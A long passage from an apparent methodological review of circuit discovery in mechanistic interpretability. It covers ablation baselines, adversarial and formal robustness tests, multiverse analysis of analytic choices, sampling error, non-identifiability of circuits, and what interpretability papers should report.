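An easy comparison group can also make a circuit look clean, even if the replacement value stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and all 75 ranked above every random set. That comparison can't separate the good circuits from the mediocre ones. A random set of edges may not even contain an unbroken path from the names to the output, so it is easy to beat. The random circuits of Shi and colleagues were harder to beat because they consisted of complete paths.

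Cutting a circuit can also do far more damage than cutting random edges even when many of the circuit's edges are unnecessary. *Circuit Condensation* further trains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges. On IOI, cutting the whole resulting circuit lowered median accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random edges left it at 0.98. Yet only 15% of the circuit's edges mattered when cut one at a time. Some of the others may compensate for each other, but the comparison with random edges doesn't show which ones the circuit needs.

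The choice of random seed can have a similar effect. Xu's nine random placebo sets for Pythia 1B gave such different results that the discovered heads could look special or unremarkable, depending on which set a researcher reported.

The choice of metric can even reverse a comparison between models. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared IOI circuits in an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one. At 85% faithfulness, the two models needed equally large circuits. At stricter thresholds, the adversarially trained model needed fewer edges, because the ordinary model's faithfulness levelled off after 85 to 90%. But the area under the whole curve of faithfulness against size favoured the ordinary model. The study argues that sizes below 85% aren't worth comparing, since neither set of edges reproduces the behaviour well enough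 to count as a circuit. That is a sensible reason for a threshold, but a researcher who preferred the opposite conclusion could report only the area.

The zero point of a score deserves the same attention. *Causal scrubbing* reports the percentage of loss recovered:

$$100 \times \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

*L*<sub>model</sub> is the model's normal loss, and *L*<sub>scrubbed</sub> is its loss after the swaps that test the explanation. *L*<sub>random</sub> is its loss after the correct answers are shuffled among the prompts, so that its predictions are unrelated to them. This loss is higher than the loss from an uninformed guess, because the model is still confident even though its answers are no better than chance.

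Take a model that chooses between two equally common answers, gives its choice a probability of 0.9, and is right 90% of the time. Its loss is 0.325. With shuffled answers it is right half the time, and its loss rises to 1.204. Now suppose the explanation is so poor that the scrubbed model gives both answers 50% on every prompt, for a loss of 0.693. The explanation has recovered nothing about which answer is right, but its score is

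$$100 \times \frac{1.204 - 0.693}{1.204 - 0.325} \approx 58\%$$

Using the uninformed guess as the zero point would give 0%.

The baseline is a randomised loss because the method is meant to explain why the model makes the guesses it does, including confident mistakes, and a model that makes no confident guesses has already changed in a relevant way. *Causal scrubbing* also warns that the percentage can exceed 100% or fall below 0%, and is "not very meaningful as a fraction". It is useful for comparing two explanations of the same behaviour, but writing that an explanation "accounts for 58% of the model's performance" would be a misuse of it.

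Changing the replacement value can also change the score of the fully ablated model, which serves as the zero point. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia 2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When they ablated the whole model with mean values, its accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing. With resampled values it was 0%, because the replacement always came from a prompt about a player of a different sport. The circuit alone also scored 0% with resampled values. This doesn't contradict the claim of the circuit's discoverers, who were only trying to locate where the model recalls the sport.

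### Circuits that exploit the ablation

In all these cases, the researcher already has a circuit and chooses a test that makes it look good. A search can also choose a circuit that suits one particular ablation, as a recent debate about weight-sparse models illustrates.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They tested 20 simple Python tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15 while every other node was held at its mean. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality. Ablating a circuit's few nodes severely harmed performance on the task, which is evidence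 that those nodes are necessary.

However, the search had optimised each circuit to score well under mean ablation, so the good score was partly guaranteed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, which requires a circuit to keep working when the ablated nodes take any values they had during pretraining. In early experiments, this requirement was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

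They argue that mean ablation is nevertheless unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help. This is plausible for a circuit chosen in advance. But a search tries many sets of nodes and keeps those that perform well, so it can find the cases where unnatural activations help, even if most do harm.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* tested whether pruning can find a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have. Its author trained small two-layer models on simple stories, then pruned them to find circuits for specific tasks. One real task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". The author then replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that "is" should follow a man's name and "when" a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with an accuracy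 above 95% on the nonsense task. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but the nonsense task should not have produced a working circuit at all, because the model had never learned that behaviour.

A circuit for a real task can also be wrong, by solving the task in a different way than the original model does. In the original model, an attention head at the end of the sentence attended to the earlier name. The pruned circuit contained none of the nodes that direct this attention, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still solved the task because the remaining nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

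The author also ran the search 100 times on a simplified IOI task with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names always belonged to people of opposite genders, so a circuit could pick the pronoun that matched the first name or the one that didn't match the second. Of the 100 runs, 77 reached the target loss. Many of these circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, which means they had used the second name. The original model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it must have mostly used the first name. A researcher who ran the search once could have published either kind of circuit with a good score.

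Part of the explanation is layer normalization, which magnifies whatever an ablation leaves behind, as it does in self-repair. A few nodes that each push slightly towards the right answer can then be enough to produce it. When the author held the normalization at the original model's scale, the search needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. Holding the scale fixed made the IOI circuits generalise better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so it isn't a complete remedy.

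These results don't show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong, because the replication used different tasks and much smaller models, and replaced activations with zeros instead of means. The author had switched to zeros early on because they gave smaller circuits, but later wrote that means might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the task of matching a pronoun to a name. A reply to the post reports the opposite, that zeros generally give larger circuits than means. A researcher who always picks the value that gives the smaller circuit would therefore use zeros in one project and means in another.

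### Testing against the worst ablation

A circuit that exploits one ablation should do badly under others. Suppose that two components outside a circuit, *c* and *d*, add 4 to the output and subtract 4 from it, while the circuit itself contributes 6. Ablating both with zeros leaves the output at 6, for a faithfulness of 100%. But neither component is idle:

| Ablated components | Output | Share of the full model's output |
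|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 100% |
| Both | 6 | 100% |
| Only *d* | 10 | 167% |
| Only *c* | 2 | 33% |

If *c* and *d* were irrelevant, the output would be 6 in every row. The usual faithfulness test checks only the row where both are ablated.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) makes the stricter requirement part of its method. The method splits the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces, called subcomponents. For each token in a text, a second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is, as a number *g* between 0 and 1. The method may then multiply the subcomponent by any number from *g* to 1. An unnecessary subcomponent (*g* = 0) can therefore be removed, partly removed or kept, while a necessary one (*g* = 1) has to stay.

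An adversary picks the combination that changes the model's predictions the most:

$$\max_{g_i \le m_i \le 1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\ \big\|\ M(x;\, m)\big)$$

There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the adversary starts from one and improves it step by step with gradient ascent. Training the subcomponents against this adversary discourages sets whose effects only happen to cancel. The finished model still gave way when the adversary had longer to search:

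| Steps taken by the adversary | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A researcher could therefore also choose the number of steps that gives the most favorable result. Reporting only the first row would make the decomposition look fairly robust, but Bushnaq and colleagues say it is clearly not robust to 160 steps or more.

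They add that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. One reason is that a good circuit could fail an adversarial test because of noise. In an invented example, 1,000 irrelevant components affect the logit difference, half adding 0.01 each and half subtracting 0.01 each. Ablating them all changes nothing, and ablating a random half typically changes the logit difference by about 0.16. But an adversary that ablates only the 500 positive ones lowers it by 5, which is more than GPT-2 small's whole logit difference on IOI.

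Giving the adversary less freedom helps. When Bushnaq and colleagues measure robustness, they make it use one shared pattern for a batch of 128 texts, so it can't adapt to the noise in each text. They also find that random combinations do much less damage. A worst-case score is therefore most useful when it is reported with an average one and used to compare circuits that faced the same adversary.

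*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* varies the replacement values and leaves the set of ablated components fixed. It calls a circuit *patching-robust* if its output stays within a tolerance *δ* of the full model's for every replacement that the network could produce on some region of inputs *Z*:

$$\big\|\, f_C(x \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(x) \,\big\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in \mathcal{H}_{\bar{C}}(Z)$$

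Here *f*<sub>G</sub> is the full network, *f*<sub>C</sub> is the circuit, and *α* is a set of activations for the complement *C̄*. All the values in *α* come from the same input, so the adversary can't combine activations that never occur together.

The study joins a copy of the circuit to the full network, feeds the network's activations into the copy's ablated components, and uses verification software to bound the difference between the two outputs for every input in a chosen region. Sampling cannot prove such a bound because the region contains infinitely many inputs. In the study's experiments on vision models, tiny perturbations broke circuits that had passed tests on sampled inputs. The guarantee covers only the chosen region and tolerance, so a researcher could still make a circuit look robust by choosing a small region.

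### Freedom of choice and selective reporting

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier papers on language models and found that no two matched on all six choices. The field had no standard method, so researchers had a lot of freedom. None of this establishes that they chose baselines to get cleaner results. Showing that would require a record of tests they ran but didn't report.

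The choices behind the published 87% don't look like an attempt to get the highest number. Using means and specific token positions raised the score, but Wang and colleagues also averaged before dividing and used a small reference set, both of which lowered it. Li and Subramani report results for more than one replacement value, as does *Function Induction and Task Generalization*.

A researcher can also choose a flattering baseline without meaning to mislead anyone. The author who switched to a baseline of zeros because it gave smaller circuits said so openly and later questioned the decision. The switch was natural because the method was supposed to produce smaller circuits at the same loss.

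The best defence of using different ablations is that they answer different questions. Gao and colleagues chose mean ablation over activation patching partly for this reason. In one of their tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Patching between paired prompts made it easier to get good scores. But both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copies the name, which they wanted to explain.

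This defence works if the question determines the ablation before the researcher sees the scores, and if the conclusion is no broader than the question. *Circuit Condensation* meets the second requirement because it uses corrupted values for every circuit it compares and says that its edge counts don't imply that the circuits would work with everything else set to zero. The way a researcher describes a circuit also settles some choices. Miller and colleagues point out that a researcher who describes a circuit as a set of edges should test it by ablating edges, and one who names token positions should test it at those positions.

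The defence fails when the question changes along with the result. In the two-component example, a researcher who reports both 67% necessity from the corrupted value and 100% faithfulness from clean means would need to say what question they used the clean means to answer. That is hard to do because the clean-mean ablation removes nothing.

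## Measuring how far a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices

Two careful researchers can study the same behaviour in the same model and publish different circuits, even if neither was seeking a favourable result. A reader who sees only one paper can't tell how much of its conclusion comes from the model and how much from the researcher's choices. To find out, a researcher can run the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and count how often the conclusion changes. Psychologists call this a *multiverse analysis*.

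### Running every defensible analysis

In 2011, the psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn warned that undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analysing data lets researchers present almost anything as statistically significant. In 2016, Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis, in which the researcher lists the defensible options for each choice and runs every combination. Each combination, such as mean ablation of edges scored by logit difference on a particular set of prompts, is a *specification*.

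In 2020, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson described the *specification curve*, which plots the results of all the specifications from lowest to highest. A panel underneath marks the options used for each result. If the high faithfulness scores all came from mean ablation, the marks for mean ablation would cluster at the high end of the plot. If the marks for an option are spread evenly, that option probably matters little.

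The list should contain only options that a competent researcher could defend. It should exclude the faulty script that Huang audited, which would change many results, but only because of a bug. The specifications aren't a random sample, so a conclusion that 60% of them support does not have a 60% chance of being true.

### Flip rate and modal share

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, summarises a multiverse with two numbers. The *flip rate* is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different conclusions:

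$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here *N* is the number of specifications and *n*<sub>c</sub> is the number that lead to conclusion *c*. The *modal share* is the proportion of specifications that lead to the most common conclusion:

$$\pi^* = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Suppose that a behaviour is attributed to early layers under six of ten specifications, to late layers under three and to middle layers under one. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of specifications, and 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 of them agree, so the flip rate is 1 − 36/90 = 0.6. The modal share is 6/10, which is also 0.6 by coincidence. If the middle-layer result had been late layers instead, the modal share would still be 0.6 but the flip rate would fall to 0.53.

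A high flip rate means the conclusion is unstable, while a high modal share means it is stable. The flip rate also depends on how many conclusions are possible. With many specifications, it can't go much above 0.5 for two possible conclusions or 0.89 for nine.

### A multiverse for the IOI task

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale asked whether a circuit could serve as evidence in such a filing. That would require two competent analysts with the same model and software to reach compatible conclusions.

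Mahale studied IOI in GPT-2 small and took every option from a published implementation. The last column shows the flip rate that remains when all the analysts agree on that one choice.

| Choice | Options | Flip rate with this choice fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 | 0.594 |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 0.701 |
| Objective used to search for the circuit | 6 | 0.702 |
| Threshold for the circuit's size | 3 | 0.707 |
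| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 0.709 |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 0.723 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 0.731 |

Only five of the seven types of ablation use corrupted prompts, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation type and corrupted prompt. Multiplying by the other options gives 15,840 specifications. Mahale had planned 18,480, but every run with a seventh search objective crashed.

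Mahale pre-registered the analysis plan in a public repository before the main run. Under the plan's rule for accepting circuits, 8,279 specifications produced no circuit and the other 7,561 produced one each. For each circuit, a fixed program wrote a short statement of whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed in size.

Pairs of specifications gave different statements 73.2% of the time, far above the 20% threshold for instability that Mahale had set in advance. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of specifications, and the next most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, came from 28.5%. If circuit size is ignored, 47.9% of specifications placed the circuit in early layers, 43.6% in late layers and 8.5% in middle layers.

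The median pair of circuits had only 4% of their combined edges in common, so the main problem doesn't seem to be similar circuits falling on either side of a category boundary, which can happen with any set of categories. Moving the boundaries between the size categories also changed little, with flip rates between 0.70 and 0.77 for all the alternatives Mahale tried.

The metric had the largest effect on the statements, but it explained only 0.7% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size. The interaction between the type of ablation and the type of corrupted prompt explained 78.8%. Mahale concludes that a standards body that looked only at the circuits' structure would standardize the ablation and do almost nothing to make filings more stable.

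That comparison may understate the ablation's effect, because the flip rates in the table come from fixing one choice at a time. When two choices interact, the effect of one depends on the other, so fixing the ablation alone probably would not remove the interaction. Fixing the ablation and the corrupted prompts together might lower the flip rate much further, because a circuit's size strongly influences its statement.

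### How circuit size misleads

Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random sets of edges of the same sizes. Over the whole multiverse, the discovered circuits looked less stable than the random sets, with a flip rate of 0.732 against 0.677. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered ones were more stable, with a flip rate of 0.275 against 0.423.

The reversal comes from the largest sets. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in Mahale's analysis, and a random set of 1,000 or more touches every attention head and MLP block. It therefore always produces the same statement. This makes random sets look stable for a reason that has nothing to do with finding a mechanism. A selection of sizes shows the change:

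| Edges in circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.454 | 0.733 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.579 | 0.658 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.426 | 0.142 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.571 | 0.000 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The flip rate of 0.275 also makes the discovered circuits look much more stable than they are. It counts every pair of equal-sized circuits once, so the most common sizes dominate it. Pairs of 10-edge circuits make up 53% of the total, and pairs of 10,000-edge circuits, which never disagree, make up another 36%. Without circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 edges, where every statement is the same, the flip rate is about 0.45 for discovered circuits, which is still better than the rate of about 0.70 for random ones.

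The smallest circuits barely perform the task, choosing the right name about 51% of the time when guessing would give 50%. Many of them probably qualified through a metric called comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit. The acceptance rule discarded only 0.3% of the specifications that used comprehensiveness, but 78% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%.

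An analyst who required a circuit to perform the task would have rejected many of these circuits, so the 73.2% may overstate how often careful analysts would disagree. Mahale argues that it is a lower bound, because the software lacks some defensible options, such as optimal ablation. But adding an option would lower the flip rate if it mostly led to the most common statement.

### A criterion for filing a claim

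Mahale proposes that a provider should be able to file a claim only if enough specifications agree on it:

$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here *α* is the share of dissenting specifications that the regulator will tolerate. Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require modal shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. The IOI claim's modal share is 41.1%, so it fails all three. Even the vaguest statement Mahale tested, which had two possible versions, reached only 72.9%.

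The provider would also have to publish the list of options, with a source for each, and the program that turns circuits into statements. In the filing, it would report the flip rate and the share of specifications discarded under each option. The procedure is fairly practical because the regulator would not need to decide which specification is correct.

The provider still draws up the list, and a narrower list will usually produce more agreement. Agreement also doesn't make a claim true. Mahale's 10,000-edge circuits had a modal share of 100%, but so did random sets of 10,000 edges. A provider who considered only circuits that large would meet the criterion without having learned anything about the model. The criterion would be more useful with a null test, such as requiring the discovered circuits to agree more than random ones of the same size.

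Mahale's study is a single-author preprint on one model and one task, and its acceptance rule discarded 52% of the specifications. Mahale pre-registered a replication on Pythia 160M but had not run it as of the August 2026 version, and no later results seem to be available.

### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with few edges in common may still describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by varying only how often the prompt's words appeared in the model's training data. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, so the correct continuation was the target.

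The researchers drew all the words in each prompt from one of four frequency bands or from a control mixture. They used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with three sets of prompts for each of the five conditions. This gave 75 circuits.

Overlap here is the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.366 between circuits from different bands and 0.385 between circuits from the same band. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently. Although circuits from the same band differed, a circuit from one set of prompts had, on average, 99.0% to 101.7% of its original accuracy on another set from that band.

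Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges that appeared in only one condition by adding them to the edges common to all five. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on prompts from the condition where they had found the edges, and by 0.733 on prompts from the other conditions. The benefit on the other conditions was therefore 97% as large, and in the other models it was between 81% and 96% as large. They call this *phantom specialization*, meaning that the edges look specific to one kind of input but help on all of them.

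They also checked that their method could detect real specialization. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for copying and for recall. In those models, edges specific to one task gave no benefit on the other.

### A warning about significance

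A small advantage for the original condition did remain. As described earlier, the study attributed it to the resampled values, because it was not significant with means and vanished with zeros. The sizes of the advantages, in accuracy points, make that explanation less certain:

| Model | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.000 |
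| Pythia 410M | 0.016 | 0.068 | −0.001 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.028 | 0.069 | 0.000 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.001 |

In the three largest models, the advantage was two to four times as large with mean ablation as with resampling. With means it was not significant because the results varied more, so the lack of significance can't show that resampling created the advantage. Zero ablation is uninformative for these models because the added edges raised accuracy by at most 0.004 on any prompts. The clearest support for the advantage being an artefact comes from Pythia 160M, where the edges raised accuracy under zero ablation by 0.127 both on their own condition and on the others.

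Bayat Makou and colleagues warn about this kind of comparison in their second experiment, which tested whether models choose "is" or "are" to match the subject of a sentence. On the original band, Pythia 410M had a significant advantage of 0.019 with resampled values and a nonsignificant advantage of 0.002 with zeros. But a direct test of the difference between the two ablations gave *p* = 0.22. A result that is significant under one ablation and not under another doesn't establish that the two ablations give different results, so a researcher has to test the difference itself. The warning applies equally to the copying task.

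The remaining advantage is small under either explanation, so it hardly affects the main finding. Most of the benefit from the condition-specific edges extended to the other conditions.

### Do unrelated errors mean different mechanisms?

If the circuits found in Mahale's study all describe the same computation, the flip rate may reflect only which of them the search happened to return.

Mahale replies that the circuits do not get the same prompts right. Any two agreed on whether they had answered correctly on 60% of prompts, but two circuits that are often right will agree on many prompts by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

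$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

The circuits are not interchangeable prompt by prompt, but they may still contain the same mechanism. The smallest circuits were close to guessing, and independent guesses agree only as often as chance predicts. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time, so their kappa depends on a few errors. Suppose two circuits contain the same mechanism, but ablating the rest of the model makes each one independently err on a random 5% of prompts. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of prompts, which is exactly the agreement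 expected by chance, so kappa is zero.

The results of Bayat Makou and colleagues show that this can happen. Their pairs of circuits from the same band also had a kappa near zero, although the circuits worked almost equally well on each other's prompts. A more convincing reply would take only Mahale's circuits that perform IOI well and test whether the edges on which they differ help on the same prompts.

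Even if the two circuits shared one mechanism, the conclusions drawn from them would be unreliable. One conclusion would still be that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers, and the other that it depends mainly on late layers. A shared mechanism would explain why both circuits work, but neither conclusion would describe the whole mechanism.

### How much comes from the sample of prompts

Circuits also vary because researchers test a limited number of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result. They searched GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B for circuits that perform IOI, subject–verb agreement and the year task.

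They estimated the sampling error with the *bootstrap*. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all, and repeated the search on each. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets of the same kind. Circuit error in this table is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

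| Change to the prompts | Mean overlap between circuits | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Surprisingly, resampling the original prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. This may be partly because a large bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, so it has less variety. The rows also aren't fully comparable, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the agreement task.

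They traced part of the instability to the scores of individual edges. When they patched each edge in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of its effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Averaging over more prompts should reduce this problem. If the prompts are independent, the relative standard error of an edge's average score is the standard deviation of its scores divided by their mean and by √*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, the error is 5% if the standard deviation is half the mean and 10% if the two are equal. That is precise enough for an edge that scores far above the cutoff, but a tiny change in score can move an edge close to the cutoff into or out of the circuit. A circuit with many such edges will be unstable even if its average scores are fairly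 precise.

Changing the settings on a fixed dataset often changed the circuits even more. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of search method, averaging method and replacement value in the instruction-tuned Llama model. For each task, they measured each circuit's overlap with the median circuit of the seven. The other six circuits had overlaps between 0.086 and 0.571 on the year task, and between 0.531 and 0.960 on subject–verb agreement.

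On IOI, the lowest overlap was 0.071, but these circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. As with Mahale's smallest circuits, the low overlap is between circuits that don't explain the behaviour. Two of the seven combinations found the same six edges, but the errors were 0.69 and 0.82. The settings can therefore change a circuit's score as well as which circuit is found.

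Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap datasets is above 0.8. This is a harsh rule for small circuits, because two six-edge circuits that share five edges overlap by only 5/7, or 0.71. Overlap also doesn't measure whether the edges that change are important.

### When several explanations fit equally well

When two circuits explain a behaviour equally well, even unlimited data would not single out one of them. This problem is called *non-identifiability*. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a circuit as non-unique if a different circuit also reproduces the full model's behaviour to within a tolerance *ε*. In the strong form, the overlap between the two circuits, measured by the Jaccard index, is also far below 1. Two circuits can meet these conditions under mean ablation but not under resampling.

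*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an earlier study by some of the researchers behind the variance analysis, demonstrated non-identifiability in networks trained on simple logical functions. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation, so the result can't be due to an incomplete search.

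Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check every subset of a small group of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this for two-step questions, such as one that goes from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris".

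Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For some questions where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model was less confident (a logit difference below 4), but for only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results.

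These subsets don't have to be separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, so many small effects can add up to change the model's answer. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by 1. If the difference starts at 3.5, any four neurons will change the answer, and there are many ways to choose two separate groups of four. If it starts at 6.5, changing the answer takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must share at least two. This would produce the pattern that Yavuz found even if all 12 neurons had the same function.

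A model can also use several real mechanisms for one task, each for a different kind of prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found little overlap between circuits from different prompt templates, even in a model with only 3.7 million non-zero weights out of 110 million. The paper attributes this to the model using different circuits for different templates, but phantom specialization could also produce low overlap.

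The different sources of disagreement call for different tests:

| Source of disagreement | What more prompts would do | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Reduce it | Resample the prompts and keep every setting the same |
| Analytic choices | Leave it in place | Change one setting and keep the prompts the same |
| Several circuits that fit equally well | Leave it in place | Use many prompts and one specification, and look for equally faithful circuits with little overlap |
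| Several mechanisms within one task | Leave it in place | Find a circuit for each kind of prompt and test it on the others |

Results that disagree because of analytic choices can both be correct. In a separate experiment on capital cities, Yavuz zeroed 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B and the logit difference fell by 27%. Replacing the same neurons' activations with those from other questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. Together, the two results show that the answer depended on a constant signal from these neurons, which carried no detectable information about the particular country.

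Several circuits that fit equally well may be different partial descriptions of one large mechanism, rather than independent ways to do the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that only ablating several circuits together could establish that a model has independent pathways. Their results so far point towards a shared mechanism. Removing any single circuit cut accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six, whereas a complete second pathway should have kept working. But these ablations used resampled values, which can insert misleading information, so they may have disrupted a second pathway that would otherwise have survived.

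## What a report should contain

A reader can't judge a circuit's reported faithfulness of 87% without knowing how the researcher measured it and what else they tried. Several groups have proposed what interpretability papers should disclose, and a few have checked what papers disclose now.

### Describing the ablation

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. Their six choices and the metric describe the procedure compactly. For the published IOI score, the description would be: attention heads; whole outputs, not edges; means over about seven three-name prompts per template; only the token positions in the circuit's description; a clean run; the complement ablated; average logit difference of the circuit divided by that of the full model. A reader could use this to rerun the test, and could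 also notice that the test ablates heads although the claim is about edges.

Reports can easily omit choices that don't look like choices, such as the token at which an ablation's effect is measured. A sparse autoencoder feature is active at many tokens, and researchers usually measure the effect of removing it at the token where it is most active, but that token depends on the autoencoder. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting weights, so that each feature had a counterpart in the other five. On average, a feature and its counterpart in another autoencoder were most active at the same token in only 13.9% of cases. When Noël measured each feature's effect at its own most active token, 7.6% of the variance in effects appeared to come from differences between autoencoders on particular features. When Noël used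 shared tokens, this component was indistinguishable from zero.

Adjusting for the size of the intervention can reverse a result. Noël compared a trained autoencoder's rarest features with matched features from a random autoencoder. The trained features typically had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of change to the activation. Both differences were statistically significant.

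Noël also checked five published papers that ablate single features. In the sections Noël reviewed, four didn't state the token position, and the fifth described one hand-picked token. Noël notes that this shows only what the papers report, not what the researchers did, and that an earlier draft of Noël's own paper also left out the position.

### Stating what the result should establish

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a broader list, which covers the explanation as well as the intervention.

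| Item | What it means for a circuit claim |
|---|---|
| Target | The behaviour, the prompts, the interventions the circuit should predict, and the measure of error |
| Residual error | How much of the behaviour the best circuit still gets wrong |
| Identifiability | Whether other circuits fit equally well, and if so, which ones |
| Uncertainty | How much the result varies across seeds, datasets and analytic choices |
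| Nulls | What the same method finds in random networks or with shuffled labels |
| Scope | Whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain |

Residual error and uncertainty are easy to confuse. If a circuit's faithfulness is 60%, with an interval from 59% to 61%, the estimate is precise, but the circuit still fails to reproduce much of the behaviour.

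Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to list the assumptions that connect a measurement to a causal claim. In activation patching, one assumption is that the circuit contains every pathway behind the behaviour, and another is that patching doesn't activate a pathway that is normally dormant. For each assumption, they want researchers to give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it, and to explain how the conclusion changes if the assumption fails.

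Lin and Liu examined ten papers, which they chose to cover several methods. None had a section on such assumptions, and seven offered no evidence that could have shown the claim to be false. The coding seems harsh in places. It includes the IOI paper among the seven, although Wang and colleagues looked for missing parts of their own circuit and found some. Lin and Liu also report that none of 30 papers in a larger sample had a section on assumptions, but the coders for that sample read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen such a section.

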